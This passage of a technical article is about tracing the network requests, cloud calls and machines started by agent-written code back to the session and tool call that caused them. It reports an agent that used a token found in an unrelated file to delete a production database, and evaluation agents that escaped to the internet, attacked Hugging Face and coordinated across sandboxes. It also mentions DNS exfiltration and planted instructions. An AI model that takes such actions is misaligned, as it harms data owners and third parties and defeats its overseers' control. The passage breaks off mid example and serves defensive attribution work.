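The header helps only if the receiver records it. It then links the request to what happened next, which the log can't do. If refresh.py calls the company's catalogue service directly, the catalogue's span has the proxy's span as its parent, and the catalogue's database queries appear beneath it. An engineer can follow the trace from one of those queries back to the tool call.

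Even an instrumented service may not continue the trace. Datadog's *trace context propagation* documents a setting called `restart`, which makes a service start a new trace when it receives a valid trace header. If the service keeps no reference to the old trace, an engineer has to match the service's records to the proxy's log by time and URL.

A missing log entry doesn't prove that a script made no request, because OpenShell's log writers can drop events under pressure, according to NVIDIA. OpenShell keeps three daily files in each format, and with Docker or Podman it stores them in memory. An operator who wants to be able to investigate a session a month later has to copy its logs elsewhere before the sandbox's supervisor shuts down.

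### Adding headers from the kernel

A company can add trace headers without a proxy by running OBI on the machine where the code runs. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* explains that OBI rewrites outgoing network packets to include a traceparent header. This feature is off by default and works for plain HTTP in any programming language.

With HTTPS, the program has already encrypted the request when OBI handles the packets, so OBI can't read the request's headers or add to them. OBI instead puts the trace context in the TCP/IP part of the packet, where only another OBI installation can read it. An egress proxy would lose this context because it ends the original connection and sends new packets. The supplier would therefore receive no traceparent header from refresh.py.

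Go programs are an exception. OBI can write the header into a Go program's memory before the program encrypts the request, so it needs no interception or extra CA. But it needs extensive privileges on the machine, and a Linux protection that usually comes with Secure Boot blocks it from writing to the program's memory.

OBI also chooses the parent differently. It was made for services that receive a request and then make others to fulfil it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Trace context association in OBI*, OBI looks for an incoming request on the same thread as the outgoing one, or on a thread whose child process is making the outgoing request. If a tool server started refresh.py while handling a request, OBI might name that request as the parent. If OBI finds no incoming request, it starts a new trace. OpenTelemetry lists background jobs and delayed tasks among the cases that can go wrong,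 which would include the nightly script.

For agent-written code, the proxy is usually the better choice because so much of the web uses HTTPS. OBI is more useful on the receiving end. It reads incoming trace headers automatically, so a company could run it beside an old, uninstrumented internal service to record the headers that the proxy adds.

### Pinned certificates and private trust lists

Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key from a server, a practice called pinning. They reject the proxy's certificate even when the sandbox trusts the CA that signed it.

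The simplest response is to exempt the server from interception, as `tls: skip` does in OpenShell. The proxy then forwards the encrypted traffic without reading it, so it can't add a header. Its log records the destination, the time and perhaps the program, but not the full URL.

*Connection Escrow* (2026) instead uses the same kind of eBPF hook that AgentSight uses to read model traffic, and copies up to 16 KiB of each write. The program still connects directly to the real server and checks its certificate, so certificate pinning doesn't interfere. Each copy records which thread made the write, which an engineer could use to find the process and the tool call.

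Connection Escrow uses the text to decide whether a connection may proceed. If no text arrives before a timeout, perhaps because the program contains an encryption library that the hook doesn't recognize, the system refuses the connection instead of letting it go unrecorded. However, the hook only copies the text and doesn't add a trace header.

Many programs that don't pin certificates still keep a list of trusted CAs separate from the system's. Cloudflare's *outbound traffic* describes a "best effort" at startup to make Node.js, `curl`, Python's Requests library and Git trust the sandbox's CA. OpenShell sets six environment variables for the same purpose. Freestyle notes that Java needs a separate import and that a container started inside the sandbox needs its own copy of the certificate.

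A script that clears its worker's environment can remove these variables along with TRACEPARENT. Unlike the loss of TRACEPARENT, the loss of these variables makes the worker's request fail with a certificate error, which somebody is likely to notice. The agent might respond by turning off certificate checks in its script. That is poor practice, but if the network forces traffic through the proxy, the proxy still logs the request.

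### Protocols other than HTTP

A script can also use SSH, a database's own protocol or a raw TCP connection, none of which has a place for a traceparent header. Products handle this traffic differently.

According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, only traffic on ports 80 and 443 reaches the handlers. Containers have internet access by default, so a script's connection to port 22, or to a website on port 8443, does not appear in the handler's log. A developer who wants a complete record has to set `enableInternet = false`, which blocks such connections.

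Freestyle's transparent setup leaves other ports uninspected but blocks UDP traffic on port 443, which HTTP/3 uses, so clients fall back to ordinary HTTPS that the proxy can read. Docker's sandboxes send all outgoing TCP traffic through a proxy on the host, which forwards anything other than HTTP and HTTPS transparently but still applies the operator's destination rules. OpenShell also relays permitted non-HTTP traffic without reading it, but logs the program and the destination.

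An operator can block traffic the task doesn't need and accept a connection-level record of the rest. For a database, that record shows, for example, that process 4212 connected at 14:06:50, but the queries are only in the database's own log.

With internet access off, Cloudflare still permits DNS lookups, but only through its own DNS servers. This stops a script from contacting a DNS server of its choice. However, an ordinary DNS server passes a lookup on to the domain's name server, so a script could still send out a few bytes at a time inside the names it looks up, and the handler would not record these lookups.

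### What the headers disclose

When the proxy adds a traceparent header to a request to a supplier, it sends the supplier an identifier it has no use for. If refresh.py fetches pages from three suppliers under one trace ID, the suppliers could compare records and learn that the requests came from the same job.

The W3C working group at one point described the privacy concerns about this header as theoretical. Doty questioned that wording in a 2020 privacy review of the standard, noting the risk of tracking across systems and that the text left some mitigations unspecified or discouraged them. The standard requires globally random IDs, which at least prevents an ID from containing a customer number or a date.

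To fix this, the proxy can add the header only for the company's own services and remove traceparent and baggage from all other requests. Cloudflare's handlers can be specific to a host, so a developer could write one for the catalogue that adds trace context and a general one that removes it. The company loses nothing by withholding the header from a supplier whose traces it can't read, because its own log already has the page fetch.

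### Permitted services that make their own requests

A service on the list of permitted destinations can fetch things that the list was meant to exclude. *Avalon-M1* describes an example from SWE-rebench V2, a set of programming tasks taken from real code repositories. For tasks in Go, the sandbox could download packages through a public module proxy, a server that fetches published Go code and passes it on. That server also supplies any later commit of the task's own repository, which may contain the solution. Copies of the repository under other owners' names are another way to get the same code.

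In such a case the egress log accurately shows a permitted request to a permitted server, but the server's own request to the code repository never passes through the egress proxy. Avalon-M1's proxy checks the path and method of each request as well as the host, so an operator can refuse particular packages. A private mirror with a fixed set of versions would be safer. For lineage, the gap is tolerable because the path names the package and version, so an engineer can work out what the script received.

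Lineage is harder to trace through services that run code. Suppose refresh.py uploads a change to a code-hosting site, and the site starts an automated build on its own machines that fetches the supplier's prices. The proxy logs the upload but not the build's traffic, which goes out through someone else's network. A traceparent header on the upload would help only if the site saved it and passed it to the build.

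The operator can log the service's reply as well as the script's request. If the reply contains a build number, the engineer can look it up in the hosting site's records. The same applies to the cloud machine, but credentials that carry the session's ID are a stronger option there.

### Harness functions as the only way out

An operator can also remove network access and let generated code act only through functions that the harness provides. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes, comes close to this. Its sandboxes typically have no connection to the outside, and any change to the cluster goes through tool servers that sit behind a gateway and hold the credentials.

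In this design, refresh.py would contain a line such as `get_prices("supplier-12")`. A small library in the sandbox would send the function's name and argument to the harness through a local socket. The harness would open a span, fetch the page and return the text.

In this design, the harness makes the web request itself, with instrumentation, so it doesn't need a CA or decryption, and pinned certificates cause no trouble. The log entry names an operation and its subject, which is easier to interpret than a web address. If the harness creates a separate socket for each tool call, the worker keeps using call-12's socket after call-13 has begun, so its requests get the right parent. The sandbox must prevent one call's processes from opening another call's socket, or requests could again get the wrong parent.

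The nightly script would fail if the harness had closed its socket by 03:00. That may be inconvenient, but it is better than running a job with no known origin. The harness could offer a scheduling function and record the session when a script uses it.

Cloudflare's handlers allow a version of this without a special library. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox requests `http://my.kv/some-key`, an address that doesn't exist on the internet, and the handler answers from a data store outside the sandbox. If a developer turns off internet access and defines only addresses of this kind, the script makes ordinary HTTP requests but can reach only the functions that handle those addresses.

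This approach is less flexible because somebody has to write each function in advance. Package installers and most libraries that the model can write code for are designed to use a network. A general function such as `http_get(url)` would restore much of the flexibility, but it amounts to an egress proxy that only specially written code can use.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* reserves an inspecting proxy for tasks that need the internet, and requires approval for them. Avalon-M1 similarly disabled network access where it could and used its proxy for the rest. For refresh.py, it would be sensible to route the page fetch through the proxy and require a harness function for scheduling jobs and starting machines. The harness would then receive the new machine's ID in the provider's reply and could store it beside the tool call.

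## Attributing cloud calls and the machines they start

The local records of refresh.py stop at a connection to the cloud provider, and the provider's records start with a key. To join them, the operator has to get the session's ID into the provider's log.

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, the request that starts a machine is `RunInstances`. AWS classes it as a management event, which its audit log, CloudTrail, records by default, so an entry exists even if nobody prepared for an investigation.

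### What CloudTrail records for a raw credential

This is the entry for the machine on the bill, reduced to the fields that matter here:

```
eventTime          14:07:12
eventName          RunInstances
userIdentity       type IAMUser, userName data-team
accessKeyId        AKIA...DATA
sourceIPAddress    203.0.113.64
userAgent          Boto3/1.35
responseElements   instanceId i-0c5e8d21
```

IAM is AWS's system for identities and permissions. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the type `IAMUser` means the request used the credentials of an IAM user, a permanent identity that can have long-lived keys. The engineer therefore knows whose key it was, when the request arrived and which machine it started.

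The other two fields may not show which sandbox or script made a call. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the source address as the one the request came from, but if all the company's sandboxes reach the internet through one gateway, their requests all have the gateway's address. The user agent is text supplied by the client, and scripts that use the same version of Amazon's Python library send much the same text unless they change it.

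Now suppose that a second session, s-9c10, has the same key and starts a machine in the same second:

```
14:07:12  RunInstances  data-team  AKIA...DATA  203.0.113.64  Boto3/1.35  → i-0c5e8d21
14:07:12  RunInstances  data-team  AKIA...DATA  203.0.113.64  Boto3/1.35  → i-07b1f49a
```

The entries differ only in the machine's ID, which neither session had before the request. Their order doesn't identify the session either, because entries in CloudTrail's log files aren't in any specific order. Giving each agent its own IAM user would distinguish the agents but not their sessions, and one agent may run hundreds of sessions.

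### PocketOS: an agent that found a key

In one well-documented case, an agent used a key that nobody gave it for the task. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies and kept its database on Railway, a hosting platform. Both companies have published accounts.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, but it also had permission to delete volumes. A single request deleted the production database and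 its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`. Railway later recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be narrowed to one environment. The token in this case had access to the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's token-creation flow made that the easy choice. His list seems to refute Crane's claim about environments, but the only option on it that limits a token to certain operations is OAuth, which is meant for third-party apps.

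A narrower token would have limited the damage without improving the lineage. The request, which both accounts reproduce, contains only a token and a volume ID. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated it like a command from a person or an automated build. Attribution was easy because Crane had the agent's command. (He also quotes the agent's written "confession", but the model produced it afterwards, so it is much weaker evidence than the command.) If several agents and a build job had shared the token, the request alone would not have shown which of them sent it.

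### A temporary credential for each session

AWS can issue a separate credential to each agent session. An IAM role is a set of permissions with no permanent key. To use it, a caller sends an `AssumeRole` request to AWS's Security Token Service, which returns a temporary key pair and token. AWS calls the life of this credential a role session, which is different from the agent's session. The credential typically expires after about an hour, and the agent can then get another.

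A request for call-12's credential could look like this:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-compute \
  --role-session-name s-7f3a.call-12 \
  --source-identity s-7f3a \
  --tags Key=agent-session,Value=s-7f3a Key=tool-call,Value=call-12 \
  --transitive-tag-keys agent-session
```

It includes the agent's session ID in three places:

- The **role session name** becomes part of the caller's identity in the log. AWS's *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed using IAM* (2020) announced that a policy could require a particular name.
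- The **source identity** is a single value for the person or application behind the role. It can have between 2 and 64 characters.
- **Session tags** are key-value pairs, up to 50 of them, that policies can use to allow or refuse later requests.

They behave differently when the holder of one role uses it to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose that refresh.py uses its credential to assume a second role, and that the model has written "test" as the name of the new role session:

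| ID | First role | Second role | Where CloudTrail records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role session name | s-7f3a.call-12 | test | Calls made with the role |
| Source identity | s-7f3a | s-7f3a | `AssumeRole` and most later calls |
| Tag `agent-session`, transitive | s-7f3a | s-7f3a | `AssumeRole` |
| Tag `tool-call`, not transitive | call-12 | None | `AssumeRole`, for the first role only |

Transitive tags are tags the caller has marked to pass to the next role. AWS rejects a request to set an inherited transitive tag again, and the inherited value overrides a tag of the same name on the role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the source identity stays fixed for the whole role session, and AWS denies a chained request to set a different one.

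The source identity is therefore the best place for the session ID. Before AWS introduced this field, investigators had to follow a chain of roles through several log entries, possibly from several accounts, to find out who was responsible (AWS, 2021). A company that already uses the field for employees' names could combine the name and session ID in a value such as `maria@s-7f3a`, since the field allows `@`.

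An ordinary CloudTrail log includes session tags only in the entry for `AssumeRole`, so the engineer has to match a later call to that entry by the role session name or the temporary key's ID. AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys and IAM global condition* describes a way to add tags to the later entries too, but only in an event data store, which is part of CloudTrail Lake. AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* announced that CloudTrail Lake closed to new customers on May 31, 2026. AWS recommends CloudWatch for similar capabilities.

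Huawei Cloud has a similar design. Its equivalent of a role is a "trust agency", and a caller who assumes one can attach session tags and mark them as transitive so that they pass along a series of agencies. On both platforms the caller needs a separate permission to attach tags. None of the Railway token types in Abdelwahab's list has a field for a session ID, but an operator could create a new token for each session and record which session received which.

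### Credential brokers

AWS doesn't check whether a source identity is true. If refresh.py made the `AssumeRole` request itself, it could enter s-9c10 and have its machine attributed to the other session. A credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that obtains temporary credentials for the code inside, avoids this:

1. refresh.py asks for a credential at a local web address. AWS's libraries can do this automatically if an environment variable contains the address, so the script needs no special code.
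2. The broker works out which session and tool call the request came from. It can use the same methods as an egress proxy, such as one sandbox per session and one socket per tool call.
3. The broker sends the `AssumeRole` request, with the IDs filled in, under its own permanent identity.
4. It logs the temporary key's ID and returns the credential to the script.

The role also has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it. If only the broker is on the list, neither a script nor a stranger with the data team's key can assume the role under a false ID. The broker can also attach a policy that limits the credential to what the task needs.

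Only the temporary key enters the sandbox, not the permanent one. If refresh.py sends the temporary key to somebody else, CloudTrail will attribute that person's calls to s-7f3a until the key expires, because the source identity shows which session received the key, not who is using it. An unfamiliar source address may reveal that someone else is using it. An operator can keep the temporary key out of the sandbox too by having the egress proxy sign each request.

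AWS's security guidance for agents recommends something close to a broker. The agent uses AWS through an MCP server, which assumes a role and attaches tags such as `AccessType=AI`. In the sample code, the role session name is always `mcp-server-session`, and the tags mark the caller as an AI without identifying the session. This is enough for AWS's purpose, a rule that forbids agents to delete files, but a developer would have to add the session's ID to track lineage.

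AWS-managed MCP servers automatically mark each onward call, and callers can't forge the mark. The mark identifies the server, so it is the same for every agent that uses that server. If the user signed in through OAuth, AWS also attaches the sign-in session's ID to the calls. This helps narrow down which run made a call, although one sign-in may well cover several runs of an agent.

AWS warns that these marks are missing when a script calls AWS directly, as refresh.py does. The trace context in MCP messages is missing then too. A broker that serves the whole sandbox covers scripts as well as declared tools, but only if the sandbox contains no other credentials. Amazon's Python library checks the environment variables for a key before it requests credentials from a broker, so an old key left there would still produce an entry for `data-team`.

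### Session tags and resource tags

A tagged credential does not automatically tag what it creates. For the machine to have the session's ID, refresh.py has to ask for that in the request:

```python
ec2.run_instances(
    ImageId="ami-0abc1234", InstanceType="c7i.8xlarge",
    MinCount=1, MaxCount=1,
    TagSpecifications=[{
        "ResourceType": "instance",
        "Tags": [{"Key": "agent-session", "Value": "s-7f3a"}],
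    }],
)
```

The machine now has a resource tag, which looks like the session tag on the credential but means something else:

| | Session tag | Resource tag |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to | A temporary credential | A machine, disk or job |
| Shows | Which session made a call | Which session a machine belongs to |
| Lasts until | The credential expires | Somebody removes the tag or the machine |
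| Can change | No | Yes, with permission to edit tags |

The session tags on a credential and a machine can differ and both be correct. If session s-9c10 shuts down a machine that s-7f3a started, the credential used for the shutdown is tagged s-9c10, but the machine is still tagged s-7f3a. To find out which session shut it down, an engineer needs the log entry and the credential behind it, because the machine's tag identifies the session that started it.

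Resource tags are more useful for finding machines. An operator can list every running machine with the tag s-7f3a in one query, including those started months ago, without searching the log for each `RunInstances` request.

### Refusing to create untagged machines

A script can easily leave out the resource tag, so the operator should make the provider reject requests without one. In AWS's guide to session tags, a sample policy refuses to issue a role's credentials unless the request includes tags for the project, cost center and department. The same kind of condition works for machines:

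```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:RequestTag/agent-session": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent-session}"
    }
  }
}
```

`RequestTag` is the tag that the script wants to put on the machine, and `PrincipalTag` is the tag on its credential. AWS allows the request only if they match. With a credential for s-7f3a, the script can't start an untagged machine or one tagged s-9c10. (A working policy also needs statements for the disk image, the network and the permission to add tags.)

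This condition turns the session tag into a resource tag that the script can't falsify. It works only if no other policy allows the same role to start machines, because AWS accepts a request if any policy allows it and none forbids it. The script also needs permission to tag the machine while creating it, but must not have that permission afterwards, or it could change the tag. Disks need their own similar rule, since a disk can remain after its machine is deleted.

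The model still has to write the tag into the script. But unlike a missing trace header, a missing tag makes the request fail, so the agent can read the error and correct the script. AWS's error message may not identify the missing tag, so the agent's instructions should mention the required tag.

### Machines that something else starts

The policy covers machines that refresh.py starts itself. The script could also create a scaling group, which keeps a chosen number of machines running and replaces any that fail. CloudTrail links the group to the script's session because the script requested it. But AWS's scaling service starts the machines, perhaps hours later, with its own permissions. The log entries for these launches contain the service's name in a field called `invokedBy`. AWS states that CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a federated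 or workforce identity.

Resource tags can fill this gap. Each tag on an AWS scaling group has a setting that determines whether new machines get a copy. If the setting is on, a replacement started at 04:00 has the tag s-7f3a, long after the agent's session ended. If it is off, the engineer can find the group from the machine and look up who created the group, if the log goes back that far. The operator therefore needs a rule for creating groups as well as one for starting machines.

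A cluster scheduler, such as the one in Kubernetes, usually places jobs on machines that are already running. Jobs from ten sessions may share one machine, so the tag identifying a session has to go on the job rather than the machine. In Kubernetes, a label on a job doesn't apply to the job's containers unless the job's template for them also includes it. If all the containers use the machine's credential for cloud calls, their calls look alike in the log, and the operator has the shared-key problem again. Giving each job its own credential avoids this problem. For some AWS services that run customers' code, such as Lambda, CloudTrail can also record the resource that received the credentials.

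The new machine might also start another machine. It has its own credential, from a role that refresh.py chose at launch, and this credential doesn't inherit the script's session tags or source identity. One remedy is for the operator to create a role for each agent session, tag the role with the session's ID, and permit the script to give new machines only that role. A role's tags also count as tags of whoever assumes it, so under the same policy as before, a machine with the role can start others only if it tags them s-7f3a. AWS limits the number of roles in an account, so this suits a company with dozens of sessions at a time better than one with thousands.

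### From the session to a storage call

Suppose that the operator has set up a broker, the tagging policy and an ordinary role for the new machine. At 14:09 the machine saves the cleaned prices to the company's storage. The engineer finds three entries in CloudTrail:

```
14:07:11   AssumeRole     source identity s-7f3a, name s-7f3a.call-12   → key ASIA...K7Q2
14:07:12   RunInstances   key ASIA...K7Q2, source identity s-7f3a       → machine i-0c5e8d21
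14:09:30   PutObject      role session name i-0c5e8d21                  → prices/clean.csv
```

Each link in the chain depends on an ID that appears on both sides of it:

| Link | Record | Shared ID |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's session to temporary credential | Broker's log and the `AssumeRole` entry | s-7f3a, ASIA...K7Q2 |
| Temporary credential to machine | `RunInstances` entry | ASIA...K7Q2, i-0c5e8d21 |
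| Machine to its own credential | Role session name of that credential | i-0c5e8d21 |
| Machine's credential to storage call | `PutObject` entry | i-0c5e8d21 |

For the last two links, the engineer relies on how AWS names these credentials. A machine's role session appears in CloudTrail with the machine's ID as its name, according to Detection.FYI's *AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization*, a published rule for spotting stolen credentials. For SageMaker notebooks, AWS says the notebook's name appears instead.

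A person with permission to assume the machine's role directly could imitate the machine by choosing the name i-0c5e8d21. CloudTrail's `ec2RoleDelivery` field shows that a credential came from the local service that supplies machines with their credentials, so an engineer who doubts the third link can check this field.

CloudTrail classes reading and writing stored files as data events, which it doesn't log by default, so the `PutObject` entry exists only if somebody has turned on that logging. Without it, the engineer can trace the machine to the session but can't show what the machine did with the storage. CloudTrail may also omit a key's ID for security reasons. In that case, the source identity in the `RunInstances` entry still connects the machine directly to s-7f3a.

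Without the resource tag on the machine, the engineer can still trace prices/clean.csv to call-12, because none of the four links uses the tag. But an operator who lists the machines tagged s-7f3a gets an empty list while i-0c5e8d21 is still running. The operator could find this machine by searching CloudTrail for every `RunInstances` entry with the source identity s-7f3a. If this machine had started a second one, the entry for the second would contain i-0c5e8d21 but not s-7f3a, so the operator would have to repeat the search with the ID of each machine found.

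Removing the ID from the credential has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose the tagging policy is off, and the broker sets no source identity or session tags and names every role session "agent". If refresh.py tagged its machine, the operator's list still works, but it depends on a tag the script chose itself. The engineer can trace the file to the machine and the machine to the temporary key, but only the broker's log connects the key to s-7f3a. If the broker didn't save the key's ID, the engineer has only an entry that any agent could have produced.

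### Keys, resources and accounts that the tags don't reach

An agent that finds a long-lived key on disk can start a machine without contacting the broker. It might find the data team's key in an old configuration file, for example, as PocketOS's agent found its token. The operator should search sandboxes for such keys before agents find them. The operator could also use an AWS rule to refuse any request to start a machine if the request has no source identity, which would prevent an agent from starting one with a found key. But the rule would also block employees who use permanent keys, as well as machines and AWS services that start other machines. It would therefore need exceptions, and a found key might belong to an exempt caller.

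Temporary credentials at least limit how long a copy is useful. If refresh.py had written its key into nightly.sh, a raw credential would still work at 03:00, and the log would show only the data team. A temporary one would have expired, and nightly.sh would fail unless it could get a new one from the broker. Railway's MCP server also uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk, according to Abdelwahab.

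Some cloud resources can't have tags. On AWS, for example, a company can tag a DNS zone but not the individual records in it. If refresh.py adds a record to point a web address at its new machine, only the log entry for that change links the record to the session. An operator who wants to list everything a session created has to find these resources in the log or have the harness make such changes and save the IDs.

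AWS warns that log entries for deletions might not include the resource's tags. An engineer investigating a deleted machine may need to go back to the entry for its creation.

A company can partly trace its use of roles in other accounts. Suppose a supplier lets refresh.py assume a role in the supplier's AWS account to collect price files. The source identity can be passed to that account only if both companies' policies permit it. If either company's policies don't, the request fails, so the ID isn't lost silently. AWS logs the `AssumeRole` request in both accounts, but the later calls take place in the supplier's account. The company can show that session s-7f3a obtained access at 14:06, but it has to ask the supplier what the session did there.

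If the script uses an outside account's key from the start, the company's CloudTrail may record nothing. The key could come from a planted instruction, and the script could use it to upload the company's prices to a stranger's storage. The connection goes to AWS, as the script's legitimate requests do, so a list of permitted hosts doesn't stop it. An egress proxy that decrypts the request can log it, including the key's ID, which AWS requests normally contain in readable form. AWS also suggests a "data perimeter" for agents, a set of policies that restrict them to trusted identities, resources and networks. An operator could use one to block requests made with an unknown account's key.

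## Tracing an action back to the session that caused it

The morning after the refresh, the engineer may have a complete process tree and complete logs from the proxy and the cloud provider. But the process record contains a control group ID, the proxy's entry contains a sandbox ID, and the cloud entry contains a temporary key. To use the records together, the engineer has to map these identifiers to one session ID.

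### Joining the records

The translation relies on two lists that the operator's systems keep while the session runs. The harness records which sandbox the session used and when, and the credential broker records which session and tool call received each key:

```
harness   s-7f3a             sandbox sb-19      14:01:10 to 15:12:40
broker    s-7f3a, call-12    key ASIA...K7Q2    14:07:11
```

Suppose that the proxy logs only the sandbox. The engineer can still place every record:

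| Record | Identifier in it | Where to look it up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 4212 | Control group `/agents/s-7f3a/call-12` | Not needed, since the name contains both IDs | s-7f3a, call-12 |
| Page fetch | Sandbox sb-19 at 14:06:40 | Harness's list | s-7f3a |
| `RunInstances` | Key ASIA...K7Q2 | Broker's list | s-7f3a, call-12 |

A search for s-7f3a then returns the following:

```
14:06:02   process   call-12   python3 refresh.py
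14:06:40   proxy     unknown   GET https://supplier.example/prices
14:07:12   cloud     call-12   RunInstances → i-0c5e8d21
03:00:01   process   unknown   nightly.sh connects to supplier
```

The nightly script is on the list because its file has a causal label, which leads back to a prompt but not to a tool call.

The operator should add the session ID to each record as it arrives, because the lists used to look it up may have been deleted by the time of an investigation. Each record should also keep its original identifier, so that an engineer can correct a wrong session ID. It should note how the session ID was found, because a match on a key is much better evidence than a match on a timestamp.

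A shared session ID groups the records but doesn't put them in order. Timestamps aren't reliable for this either, because clocks on different machines disagree slightly and the cloud entries here show only whole seconds. Where the order matters, the engineer should rely on the links between records. For example, the machine can't have started before the request that created it, whatever the two clocks show.

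### Sandbox, session or tool call

The joined records can identify the source of an action at three levels:

| Level | Records needed | What the engineer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A container ID or network address, with the time | Isolate the sandbox and list the sessions that used it |
| Session | A list of which session had the sandbox at that time, or a session ID on the credential | Open the transcript and find the user and the task |
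| Tool call | A control group, socket or credential for each call | Find the command and what the model had read just before it |

A chain of records is usually only as precise as its least precise record. If the broker gave the session one key for all its tool calls, the engineer could trace the machine to session s-7f3a but not to call-12, even with a perfect process tree. Knowing the session would still be enough to decide which team pays for the machine.

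If two records share no identifier, their timestamps may be the only way to link them. Developers of the ROME agent model reportedly matched network alerts to training runs this way. One match is weak evidence, but several can be strong evidence. Suppose 100 sandboxes are running and each is active on the network 10% of the time. By chance, about ten of them will be active at the time of any single alert. A sandbox that didn't cause the alerts has a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of matching three separate ones, so on average about 0.1 such sandboxes would match all three.

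This calculation assumes that the sandboxes are busy at unrelated times. If a training system starts many runs of the same task together, they may download the same packages at the same moments, and repeated matches would then be much weaker evidence.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the report on ROME's training, describes a proxy that intercepts every request from an agent's sandbox to a language model. Each request contains the complete history of the run so far. If the proxy saved these requests with a sandbox ID, and the network alerts had the same ID, the developers could trace an alert to the run's full history without comparing times.

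The delay in an investigation is the time until somebody notices an action plus the time it then takes to identify its source. Better lineage mostly shortens the second part. Several investigations in 2026 had long delays, and missing lineage was not always the cause.

### Hugging Face: 17,600 actions and no owner

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Without Hugging Face's knowledge, OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but states that the company did not know which model was behind it.

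By then, Hugging Face had used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and it says they did in hours what would usually take days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's later technical timeline. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, an average of nearly three a minute.

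Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from two sets of records:

- **The agents' logs.** The agents had worked from a code sandbox that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while responding to the attack. It could match the logged actions to shell commands and to submissions to the evaluation.
- **Its own platform logs.** These came in particular from the machines that process datasets, the programming interface (API) and the pod, a group of containers, in which the processing ran.

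The agents' logs contained the commands, and the platform logs showed what happened on Hugging Face's side. Together they gave a detailed account, but only of the actions the company could recover.

In terms of the three levels, Hugging Face could identify a sandbox, but it was only a staging point. OpenAI had the records connecting it to particular sessions. The summary describes the attacker as "the agent", although independent investigators later counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hundreds of sessions working through the same outside machine can easily look like one attacker to the company under attack.

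### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in the research network. Responders link it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised a shared internal service. They take it offline. |
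| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual API calls in OpenAI's research systems. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs. |
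| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had used on another company's storage platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported finding the same storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI service in its investigation.

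The companies therefore matched their records on stolen credentials, an account and a hostname. Nobody had recorded these details to trace an agent, and the match identified a company and an evaluation but not a session. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on July 16, a quick way to look up whose service it was might have identified the owner up to four days sooner.

According to OpenAI, the July 19 alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Without that activity, the investigation that led to the match might have started later.

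OpenAI's report establishes the dates and the evidence that the companies matched, but not whether better lineage would have shortened the delay. There is a reasonable case that it would have. On July 17, OpenAI was treating itself as a possible victim. With a searchable record of outgoing requests by session, including those that shared services made for the agents, it could have searched for connections to Hugging Face that same day. But somebody would first have had to suspect OpenAI's own agents, and the search would also have returned a lot of legitimate traffic, since AI laboratories routinely download models and datasets from Hugging Face.

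In June, responders traced the activity to the right evaluation, but on-call staff let it continue, so missing lineage was not the problem. On July 19, responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate. The monitoring would have detected the behavior sooner but would not have made it easier to trace.

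### Actions that began in another session

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

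The exchange of messages means that a complete tree for each session can still omit the cause of an action. For example:

```
session A                         session B
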